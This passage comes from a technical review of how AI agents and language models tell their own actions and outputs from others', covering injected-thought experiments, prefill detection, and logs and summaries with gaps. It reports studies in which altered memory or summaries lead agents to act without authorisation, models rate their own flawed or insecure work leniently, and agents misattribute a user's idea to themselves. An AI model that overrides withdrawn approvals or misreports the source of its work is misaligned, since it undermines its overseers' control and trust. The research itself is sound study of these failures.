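Losing the expert's evidence adds one bit to the agent's expected log loss, while false certainty makes that loss infinite, because half the time the agent gives the truth a probability of zero. It is therefore safer, at least in this game, for the agent to treat a pick of uncertain origin as its own. In practice, though, the lost evidence may be a warning. If a user shortens a timeout because the server cuts off connections after ten seconds, an agent that thinks it made the change itself will see no reason to keep it.

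### When the two rules agree

The delusion requires a hidden variable θ that influenced both the demonstrated actions and the observations. The rules give the same answer if the experts knew no more than the agent does, because P(*a* | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels out. They also give the same answer if the agent can observe θ.

When an imitator lacks information that the demonstrators had, the size of its error depends on how much it relies on its own actions, rather than its observations, to infer that information. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast might conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. The error is small if the road soon reveals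 the ice, but large if drivers respond to the forecast consistently and the road gives only weak or noisy clues.

The order of cause and effect matters too. If an agent itself puts the prize in box 1, it knows where the prize is, because its action came first and determined θ. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that an agent can't work out the effect of an intervention without knowing what causes what.

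### Training an agent to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching, needs an expert who is present during training:

1. The expert learns θ, but the agent doesn't.
2. The agent predicts what the expert would do next, then draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals the action *ā* that they would have taken, and training penalises the agent by −ln P(*ā*).
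4. The agent's own action goes into the history, the environment responds to it, and the cycle repeats.

The actions in these histories come from an agent that didn't know θ, so they contain no information about θ beyond what the agent had already observed. The trained agent therefore learns to treat its past actions as interventions. In general, recordings of experts can't replace the live expert, because once the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next or what the expert would have advised.

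Later methods reduce this dependence on an expert. In Vuorio and colleagues' method, the learner explores and uses what it finds to infer the hidden variable behind each expert recording. They prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and covering every situation. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this work to hidden variables that change during a task and that the expert only partly knows.

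*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and needed no expert for the second stage of training. In the first stage, the model learned from games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, but the experts always knew all 15 settings. The model therefore learned to expect success once a player had set the last switches, and it did so even when it was the player and had guessed the settings.

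Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between its predictions and the truth, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model no longer made predictions as if its guesses were right. Its success rate hardly changed (16% before and 17% after), since it still had no way to determine the last five settings.

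The same paper describes a related error, in which a model predicts its own future actions from what others did. In a card game, a player who plays three diamonds in a row always wins, one who starts with a heart wins half the time, and anyone else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart too, even though it would complete the run of diamonds, and so win, if it started one.

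### The evidence from language models

People who write text usually know things that a language model has no access to, so the conditions for self-delusion are common. In an imagined conversation by Ortega and colleagues, a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps mentioning them after the customer corrects it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a model that guesses "Maxwell" as a paper's author may then treat the name as established. Neither example is an experiment, and Douglas and colleagues expect the effect to weaken with the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

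In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer. In the main model, Gemma 3 12B, seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all conditions, it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. The increase in confidence was unjustified, because the model's confidence was already almost perfectly calibrated when it saw neither its answer nor any advice.

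This false confidence disappeared when the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from another language model. It then changed its answer about a third of the time, whether or not it saw the displayed one. Self-delusion would produce the false confidence but doesn't explain its disappearance, because a model that mistook its own answers for an informed stranger's should be influenced at least as much by an answer labelled as a stranger's. Gemma gave its own answer more weight than the other model's, although only the other model's could add information. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for consistency.

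In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and replaced their earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern in its summary of this work. A model trained to continue text may treat the errors as a sign of a careless writer, and so continue carelessly. That would be a form of self-delusion with the writer's carelessness as θ, but Sinha and colleagues measured only the models' accuracy, not what they inferred about the writer.

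A newer training method, on-policy self-distillation, resembles counterfactual teaching. In this method, which Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher scores each word. The teacher is a copy of the student that has seen extra information, such as the correct solution. The student learns from the teacher's corrections to its own text. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, because the student can't see the solution, the best it can do in general is match the teacher's predictions averaged over the possible solutions.

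This training has a drawback that Ortega and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover. A teacher that knows the answer has no reason to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to write them less often, although it still needs to explore alternatives. Robert and Qader cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which reasoning models' scores fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

### How an agent could know which actions are its own

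Both update rules assume that the agent already knows which actions are its own. Ortega (2014), in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, asks how it could know. For Ortega, an intervention tags an event as the subject's own doing, and without such tags a person would experience life as a "film with no recognizable protagonist". Ortega leaves open what criterion the subject uses to apply the tag, how arbitrary it is, and whether the subject has to learn it as a hypothesis. A subject that had to learn it could be certain that an event was its own action only if it had no other explanation for the event.

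An agent could identify its own actions by where they came from. The brain can use the efference copy, which Ortega and colleagues compare to treating an action as an intervention, and a software agent can use its action log. Judging by what the action was is less reliable, and it doesn't work at all for a perfect imitator. In the box game, the model and the expert each pick box 1 half the time, so the model can't tell from the pick alone who made it.

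The agent can partly learn the criterion from the results, because the expert always finds the prize and the agent finds it half the time. If the same player makes every pick, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.4 that this player is the expert, one prize raises the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.57. Five prizes in a row raise it to 0.96, while a single frog reduces it to zero. But if each pick may come from a different player, the probability for any one pick never exceeds 0.57, however many games the agent sees. The agent also has to know both success rates in advance.

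A language model usually has a simpler way to identify its own outputs, because labels in the conversation mark which turns are its own. But other people can insert text under the model's label, which will then mislead the model unless it recognises that it didn't write the words.

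## How well language models recognise their own outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token joins the text that the model reads before it generates the next. In that text, a token that the model generated looks just like one that somebody else typed. A prefill, which is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn, is even labelled as the model's. The model therefore has to infer from the text which parts it wrote.

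In principle it has good evidence. To choose a token, the model computes a probability for every possible one, so it could check how probable it finds the words now in its turn. Let π be the prior probability that words under the model's label are its own. Let *p*(*w*ₜ) and *q*(*w*ₜ) be the probabilities that the model and some other writer would produce the word *w*ₜ at that point. Then

ln [P(own) / P(other)] = ln [π / (1 − π)] + Σₜ ln [*p*(*w*ₜ) / *q*(*w*ₜ)].

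Suppose π is 0.99, so the odds that the model wrote the text start at 99 to 1. If every word is half as probable under the model as under the other writer, each word halves the odds, and seven words bring them down to 99 to 128, just below even. A line of code that any programmer would write in the same way barely changes the odds, because *p* and *q* are both close to 1. A model with no information about how the other writer writes can't estimate *q*, so it can check only whether the words match its own predictions, as a comparator does.

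### Disowning an inserted word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell when their output had been replaced. A model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

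Lindsey then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations while the model read a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this pattern to the activations for the original sentence, before the inserted word, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept "bread" as intended and also made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, to the activations for the question about it, had no similar effect. The answer therefore depended partly on what the model had computed before the word appeared.

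This closely resembles a comparator. The earlier activations supply the prediction, the inserted word replaces the sensation, and the model disowns the word when the two don't match. Lindsey's injection changes only the prediction. The "helping hands" experiment produced a similar false positive in people. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads, the parts of the network that retrieve information from earlier text, compare the intended word with the actual one, but did not identify them.

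Unlike an efference copy, a language model's prediction is not itself evidence of authorship, because the model predicts the next word of everything it reads, including the user's messages. The only evidence is how well the prediction matches the actual word, and even this can mislead, because models usually choose words partly at random and will sometimes produce one to which they gave a low probability.

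Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In a companion test, Lindsey told the models that a "thought" might be injected into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

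A model might say yes to this question only because the injection makes it more inclined to say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It seemed to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as far towards yes when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. In another task, the model had to pick out which of ten sentences the researchers had altered. It was right in up to 88% of trials, against 10% by chance, and a general leaning towards yes can't explain that.

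Larger open models seem to detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". A comparator that registered only the size of a mismatch would behave this way. Some of the reports are still doubtful, since in 29% of trials at one of the better settings Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands.

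The wording of the question can affect a model's answer more than the injection does. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) read the probability of "yes" directly from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3% with a plain question, and from 0.8% to 39.9% when the model was also given a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%.

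### Becoming more certain when reading one's own text

A model can also respond to its own text without reporting anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about the next word as they read. They used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) ln *p*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all possible next words. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and about 0.69 when it hesitates between two equally likely words. For Llama 3.1 70B the median was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, which is like choosing among about six equally likely words.

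Overall, Asvin G. and Lindsey report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text. But chat replies and web pages differ in many ways besides their author. In a stricter test, five models from different companies answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model wrote more predictable text than the rest, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

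In the stricter comparison, which is the better measure of recognition, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 for models with about 70 billion. This is much less striking than a three- or fourfold difference.

The gap also depends on training, as the published versions of the open model OLMo-3 32B from each training stage show. After pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, it showed almost no gap. Training on example answers produced a gap, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Outside that turn, the model was less certain after its own text than after other models' text. Training on preferences between answers extended the gap to text anywhere, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it. Neither training on example answers nor training on preferences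 uses text the model is writing at the time, so recognition can arise without practice on such text.

Part of the effect comes from surprise. A word's surprise, this time with natural logarithms, is *S* = −ln *p*(*w*). If a model's entropy is 1, a word it considered 5% likely has a surprise of 3.0, which is 2.0 more than expected, while a word it considered 80% likely has a surprise of 0.2, which is 0.8 less. When a model samples from its own predictions, surprise equals entropy on average. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the change in entropy after a word, Δ*H*, roughly follows

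Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*) / *H* + β.

The slope *a* was similar in chat and on web pages. The constant β was close to zero on web pages but strongly negative in chat, so in chat the model became more certain even after words exactly as surprising as it expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found an internal signal that tracks surprise. When they pushed the activations towards higher surprise, entropy rose, so the signal is a cause of the model's uncertainty.

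### Noticing and reporting

When asked, models can sometimes report that someone else wrote the start of their answer, known as a prefill. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether models use the same surprise signal to do this. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to "think of a food" and explain its choice, then to report whether its answer began with a prefill. The model tends to choose a topic before it writes its first word. As it reads the request, it stores intermediate results that it uses later, and the researchers replaced these with those from a request to describe haggis.

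The replacement made the model wrongly report a prefill when it had freely chosen another food, and stop reporting a real one when the researchers had started its answer with "Haggis is". The first error occurred in all eight subject areas tested, with at least one choice of timing. The second occurred in all five areas where the model reliably detected short prefills.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model must therefore make the comparison when it needs to report, not as it writes. It also doesn't use the surprise signal for this comparison. When the researchers applied only the part of the replacement that overlapped with the signals for surprise and entropy, the verdict didn't change. When they applied only the remaining part, it reproduced the whole effect.

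People show a similar split when they correct rotations of a cursor that they can't reliably report. In people, a Bayesian model fitted the reports and a simpler comparison fitted the corrections, but Llama's reports themselves seem to come from comparing a stored topic with the topic of the answer. Nobody has fitted a Bayesian model to those reports. The experiments used short chats with older open models, whereas a coding agent's own words alternate with files and error messages. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know whether the effect persists in that setting.

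### Asking models what they wrote

Studies that directly ask language models whether they wrote a text have given contradictory results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites studies on both sides and calls the ability to recognise one's own outputs contested. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the usual task as attribution without memory, because the model sees a finished text and must rely on regularities in how it writes.

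St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers pose the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than in the model's own turn. Judging a single text in the model's own turn is closest to what an agent has to do when it rereads its history. In that setup, every model was within 5 percentage points of chance after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability between the writers.

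Models also tended to claim the better text as their own. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. When St. Amand and colleagues asked models which text was better instead of which was their own, the answers followed almost the same pattern. Quality doesn't explain everything, though, because when models compared two texts in a user's message, adjusted accuracy was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly so for 17.

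A model's own probabilities can be used instead of quality to judge whether it wrote a text, but they depend on what came before the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) used them to identify each model's own news summaries. For Llama models, the method did not consistently beat chance when the model couldn't see the original prompt.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested single texts in the model's own turn, with the surrounding conversation intact. They first found harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether indie games are better than blockbuster games. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, as reasoning, as the start of an answer or as a complete earlier reply, and asked the model whether all the text in its turns was its own.

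Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was therefore 55% to 68%. If half the texts are insertions, then on these figures any text that Opus 4.5 disowns is an insertion, but a text it claims still has a 39% to 48% chance of being one.

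The score also depended on the instructions. With the most helpful ones, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Models warned in advance about insertions generally detected more of them, but also misclassified more of their own text as inserted.

Claude models were much better at detecting inserted reasoning when another model had rephrased it, so style was a strong cue. Whether they returned to their usual preference depended mainly on what the inserted text argued for, and style had little consistent effect. Across all models and methods, detecting an insertion and returning to the usual preference were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). When Wang and colleagues inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without reporting the insertion in 28% of cases, and reported the insertion but went along with it in only 4%.

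Wang and colleagues also tested models on longer transcripts, which contained other cues. These showed coding agents working on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own transcripts from others fairly well but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. This was partly because a program that reloaded the transcripts had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed how often models claimed the text as their own.

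Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, labelled nearly everything in the coding transcripts as not its own, including most of its own successful runs. But it ranked first of 14 models in a test where the researchers replaced single replies in fixed conversations. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning it gave an inserted reply a higher probability of not being its own than a genuine reply 80% of the time. A model's probabilities can evidently contain useful information about authorship even when it gives the same answer almost every time.

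### Credit for good work and leniency towards one's own

Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim coding runs that had succeeded than runs that had failed. Wang and colleagues call this a success bias, and it resembles the human habit of taking credit for good outcomes. But success can be evidence of authorship. Suppose a model solves 80% of such tasks, the other agents solve 50%, and each is equally likely to have produced a run. A successful run then has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, of being the model's own, and a failed run has a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. To establish a bias, researchers would have to show that models claim successes more often than their success rates justify. The same applies to the preference for better text, which makes a strong model more accurate at recognising its own outputs and a weak model less accurate.

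In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to rate pieces of work, such as a fix for a software bug. The same work appeared either in a user's message or in the model's own turn. Models tended to rate it as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own turn. Differences in ability can't explain this effect, because the work was the same in both cases.

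The extra leniency applied mostly to bad work. When the fixes were in a user's message, correctness ratings almost perfectly separated those that passed the project's tests from those that failed (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. In another test, comments hidden in the code had led models to write insecure fixes. The models were five times as likely to approve a fix when it appeared as their own.

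Telling a model that it had written a fix usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Placing the fix in the model's own turn made the rating much more lenient, but mainly when the model had in fact written the fix. When another model had written it, the leniency was much weaker and often disappeared. So the models were responding to something in the text as well as to its position, even though nobody had asked them who wrote it. This contrasts with Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes, in which telling Gemma that an answer came from another model removed its extra confidence in that answer. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long tasks with many turns, where leniency towards an early mistake could do the most damage.

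### Taking over a user's idea

An agent can also claim as its own something it read in a user's message. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to tasks from several benchmarks. On a checked version of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved fell from 90.0% to 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 80.5% to 64.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 79.8% to 71.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

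Some agents later described the user's wrong suggestion as their own idea. In one task, the user blamed a bug on the way Django, a tool for building websites, cleaned usernames. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". To measure how common this was, Wu and colleagues had a language model collect the statements in which agents attributed an idea to themselves or to the user, and mark those about the wrong suggestion. In both models analysed, agents claimed the wrong idea in the first person more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

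That increase is weaker evidence of source confusion than it seems. An agent that has just read a suggestion will discuss it more, so first-person mentions would increase even if the agent were no more likely to confuse the source. "I think" may also just express agreement. The share of all mentions that credit the user would be a better measure. Still, the quoted example is hard to read as mere agreement, because it gives a false account of where the idea came from.

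A missing record can't explain the mistake, because the suggestion was still there in a message labelled as the user's. The mistake is the reverse of self-delusion, and an agent that makes it can't weigh the suggestion by how much the user is likely to know. Wu and colleagues' agents are the newest in this group of experiments. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Khullar and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the results of those two studies may not hold for current models.

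### Prior, prediction and match

The cues in these experiments correspond fairly well to the parts of a causal inference model:

| Part of the inference | Cue | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Label on the turn; warnings about insertions | Work gets higher ratings in the model's own turn; warnings make models disown more text of both kinds |
| Prediction | Results stored while reading the request | Changing them changes whether the model claims the answer |
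| Match | Surprise, topic, style | A mismatch raises entropy or makes detection more likely |
| How others write | Quality, success, hidden tags | Models claim better work and disown text with unusual formatting |

A model can have all the parts of the inference without combining them in a Bayesian way. In the formula for authorship, the prior and the evidence add on a logarithmic scale, so a strong prior should outweigh a weak mismatch but not a strong one. Opus 4.5 had no false alarms and few detections, which is what a high prior for its own authorship would produce. Such a prior would be sensible, because most text in a model's turn is its own. But a model that had simply learned to claim text as its own unless it looked very odd would give the same results.

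Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient only when the text is their own and appears in their own turn, which suggests that models combine the two cues. The finding doesn't show how they combine them, because a rule that requires both would produce the same pattern as a weighted sum. Asvin G. and Lindsey's entropy equation has a constant that depends on the setting and a term that depends on surprise, much like a prior and evidence. However, the equation describes uncertainty about the next word, and a model can be certain of the next word in a famous speech it didn't write.

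*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closest to separating a model's default answer from the evidence against it. In Gemma 3 27B, it identifies internal features that promote the answer "no" when the model is asked about an injected thought. Other features respond to the injection and suppress the first group. Removing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

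The paper takes this as a sign that the model detects more than it normally reports, and a simple calculation supports that. With the sensitivity measure used earlier for cursor rotations, the second pair of rates gives a *d*′ of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity, but cautious enough to report only 10.8% of injections, would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The change may therefore have made the model readier to say yes without altering its evidence, as a change of prior would.

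The same paper varied the stated prior. One prompt claimed that only 20% of trials contained an injection, when half did, and also told the model to be cautious. Detection remained moderate, again with no false alarms. But the prompt changed both the prior and the instructions, so the test can't separate their effects. It also couldn't show a drop in false alarms, because there were none to begin with.

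A proper test would have two conditions, one in which 10% of the replies in the model's turn are insertions and one in which 50% are. The model would be told the true rate in each condition, and both conditions would include insertions that are easy and hard to spot. If the model follows Bayes' rule, its log odds of having written a given reply should be ln 9, or about 2.2, higher in the 10% condition, however well the reply matches what it would have written.

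## What fails when the action log is incomplete

Language models often fail to recognise their own text, so an agent has to rely on its action log, but real logs have gaps. When no entry explains a changed file, something else may have changed it, or the agent may have changed it without logging it.

### How much a missing entry proves

Let *p* be the own-action prior and *R* the log recall, the share of the agent's relevant actions that its log contains. An external change can also have a matching entry by coincidence, for example when a user edits a file just after the agent ran a command that could have changed it but didn't. Call the probability of such a coincidence *c*. If the agent made the change, the probability of finding no entry is 1 − *R*. If something else did, it is 1 − *c*. Bayes' rule then gives

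P(own | no entry) = *p*(1 − *R*) / [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

For simplicity, this assumes that a coincidental entry never fills the gap left by a lost one. In the calculations below *c* is always 0.02. That value, like the priors, recalls and clock errors, is illustrative and does not come from a measurement. With a prior of 0.5 and a recall of 0.7,

P(own | no entry) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.15 / 0.64 ≈ 0.23.

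| Log recall | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 85% |

An agent that believes its log records 99% of its actions, when it records only 70%, will put the probability that it made an unlogged change at 1% instead of 23%. It will attribute every unlogged change to something else, and be wrong about nearly a quarter of them. If the prior probability that the agent made a change is 0.9, as when it works almost alone in a folder, it will be wrong about most of them. If it also follows OpenAI's recommended rule of stopping when it finds changes it didn't make, it will interrupt the user over its own work.

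If a log misses three in ten of an agent's actions, a matching entry is still strong evidence that the agent made a change, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. Finding an entry multiplies the odds that the agent made the change by *R*/*c*, which falls from about 50 to 35 when recall drops from 0.99 to 0.7. Finding none divides the odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *R*), which falls from 98 to about 3 over the same drop.

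### Entries lost when something goes wrong

The formula assumes that an action's chance of being logged doesn't depend on what the action did. A crash violates this assumption. If a program logs each command after the command finishes, one that fills the disk or stops the program may damage files without being logged.

Suppose the log records 40% of the agent's harmful actions and 96% of its other actions, and 2% of all its actions are harmful. Checking the log as a whole would then give a recall of about 95%. If the agent finds damage with no matching log entry and has a prior of 0.5 that it was responsible, using the overall recall gives a probability of 5%, instead of the correct 38% based on the recall for harmful actions.

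The program could instead write the entry before it runs the command. The entry would then survive the crash, but the log would also contain commands that never took effect.

Selective loss can also happen without a crash. When compaction shortens an agent's history, a language model often chooses what to keep. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the next summary preserved each of 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. These rates are for instructions, so they don't estimate log recall, but they show that an overall rate can hide large differences between types of content.

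Salle and colleagues also speculate that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little incentive to restate the rule against it in a summary. If agents also have little incentive to record the forbidden actions themselves, recall would be lowest for the actions people most want to trace.

### Inexact timestamps

In the earlier file example, where the command took 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1 second, a change at 7 seconds had only a 0.8% probability of being the agent's own. That calculation relied on exact times, but a log may record when a command finished rather than when it started, or two machines' clocks may disagree.

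Suppose these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. Variances of independent errors add, so the interval between command and change now has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 seconds. At 7 seconds the density under the agent's command rises from 0.000134 to 0.0567, while the density under an external cause stays at 0.0167:

P(own | 7 s) = (0.5 × 0.0567) / (0.5 × 0.0567 + 0.5 × 0.0167) ≈ 0.77.

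At 4 seconds, where the timing fitted well, the probability falls only from 94% to 88%. Allowing for clock error therefore mainly stops the agent from ruling itself out. Its command is now the more likely cause of any change up to about 9.4 seconds later, instead of 5.5. An agent that trusts the timestamps will still calculate a 0.8% probability for its own command and wrongly look for someone else.

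A clock that is always 3 seconds slow does less harm, because the agent can measure the offset on changes whose cause is certain and correct for it. A summary that keeps the command but not its time does more harm. Timing then gives no evidence either way, and the probability that the agent caused the change returns to the prior of 50%.

### False entries and other copies' entries

With a recall of 0.7 and a prior of 0.5, a matching entry makes it 97% probable that the agent caused a change. This depends on coincidental matches being rare. Now suppose that half of the external changes come from another copy of the same agent, which writes to the same log with the same recall. The probability that an external change has a matching entry rises from 0.02 to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.36, so

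P(own | entry) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.36) ≈ 0.66.

Labels that identify who wrote each log entry can help an agent recognize its own actions. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a shared log in which each entry names both the person and the agent program that wrote it. These labels distinguish two colleagues who both use Claude Code, but not two copies of Claude Code that one person runs at once, unless they also identify the session. Only one agent program was writing live entries when the paper appeared, so the deployment had not yet tested whether the labels distinguish different programs.

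A log entry can also be false even when it is the agent's own. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they wrote to a database in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. The researchers then set the receipt in the log to report success or failure, and the database to its state before or after the write. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there.

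| State of the database | Tasks solved, receipt reports failure | Tasks solved, receipt reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Write missing | 45% | 28% |
| Write present | 38% | 49% |

In both database states, agents did better with the true receipt. When a report of success is false, the agent did issue the command, but the report is wrong about the command's effect. The comparison is imperfect because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was often a bare confirmation.

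A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues shows that editing a log to hide a mistake can make the next model less accurate. It used 319 saved states in which an agent had already entered a wrong value. When the researchers rewrote the agent's call to show the right value but left the wrong value in place, the next model got 44% of the remaining targets right, compared with 50% for the unedited log. With a note describing the mistake, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. The note describing the mistake differed from the rewritten call in several other ways, including its apparent author, so its truthfulness may not explain the whole difference between their results.

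An agent can miss its own errors even when its log is complete and accurate. In the runs that supplied those saved states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them the environment held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed. The log would have shown who entered the value, but not that it was wrong.

Summaries add entries that record no event. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 26,881 entries in summaries by a widely used compaction program and looked for a source in the environment's outputs or the previous summary. They found none for 3% of exact identifiers, 21% of decisions and 68% of open to-do items. These figures are upper limits, because their automatic judge tended to miss sources. An entry without a source may also correctly record what the agent decided, since the agent's own reasoning didn't count as a source.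 More worryingly, in 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a summary entry, and the environment's outputs supported only four of those entries.

Some of these entries concern permission. In the clearest cases in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), a user granted an approval and later withdrew it, but the agent's handoff summary left out the withdrawal. In two sets of tests, the agents that took over acted without authorisation in 24 of 120 runs, compared with none of 120 when they had the full history. Rewording the false approvals neutrally reduced the number to seven. All the summaries that improved came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, so stronger models may make this mistake less often.

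An agent's memory can mistake a record of its past actions for permission to act. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment that fed an agent's log lines back into its history. The model that maintained the agent's memory created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with four in a control with neutral text. This resembles the self-delusion described earlier, because the model treated the agent's own actions as evidence that someone had allowed them, which they are not. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate ones fell by 14.3, so the main effect was a less useful agent.

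The full history offers some protection against false entries. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers secretly altered an agent's stored notes. When they changed the plan right after the agent had written it, the agent followed the altered plan without objection. But it often noticed changes to a fact it had established several steps earlier, because the conversation still contained the fact's source web pages, which compaction would have removed.

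### Results without the actions behind them

A summary may record the 30-second timeout from the earlier example without recording whether the user or the agent chose it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) compares losing this information with the difference in human memory between remembering an event and knowing a fact. People often know something without remembering how they learned it.

Results seem to survive compaction well. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), most models kept 92% to 100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their working memory. Records of actions did worse in *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), a test by Factory, a company that sells coding agents. Factory compressed real software sessions with its own method and with methods from OpenAI and Anthropic, then asked questions about the removed history. A language model graded how well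 the answers showed which files the agent had created, changed or read. Each method averaged between 2.19 and 2.45 out of 5, its lowest score among the six categories graded. A 3 for created files means knowing most of them.

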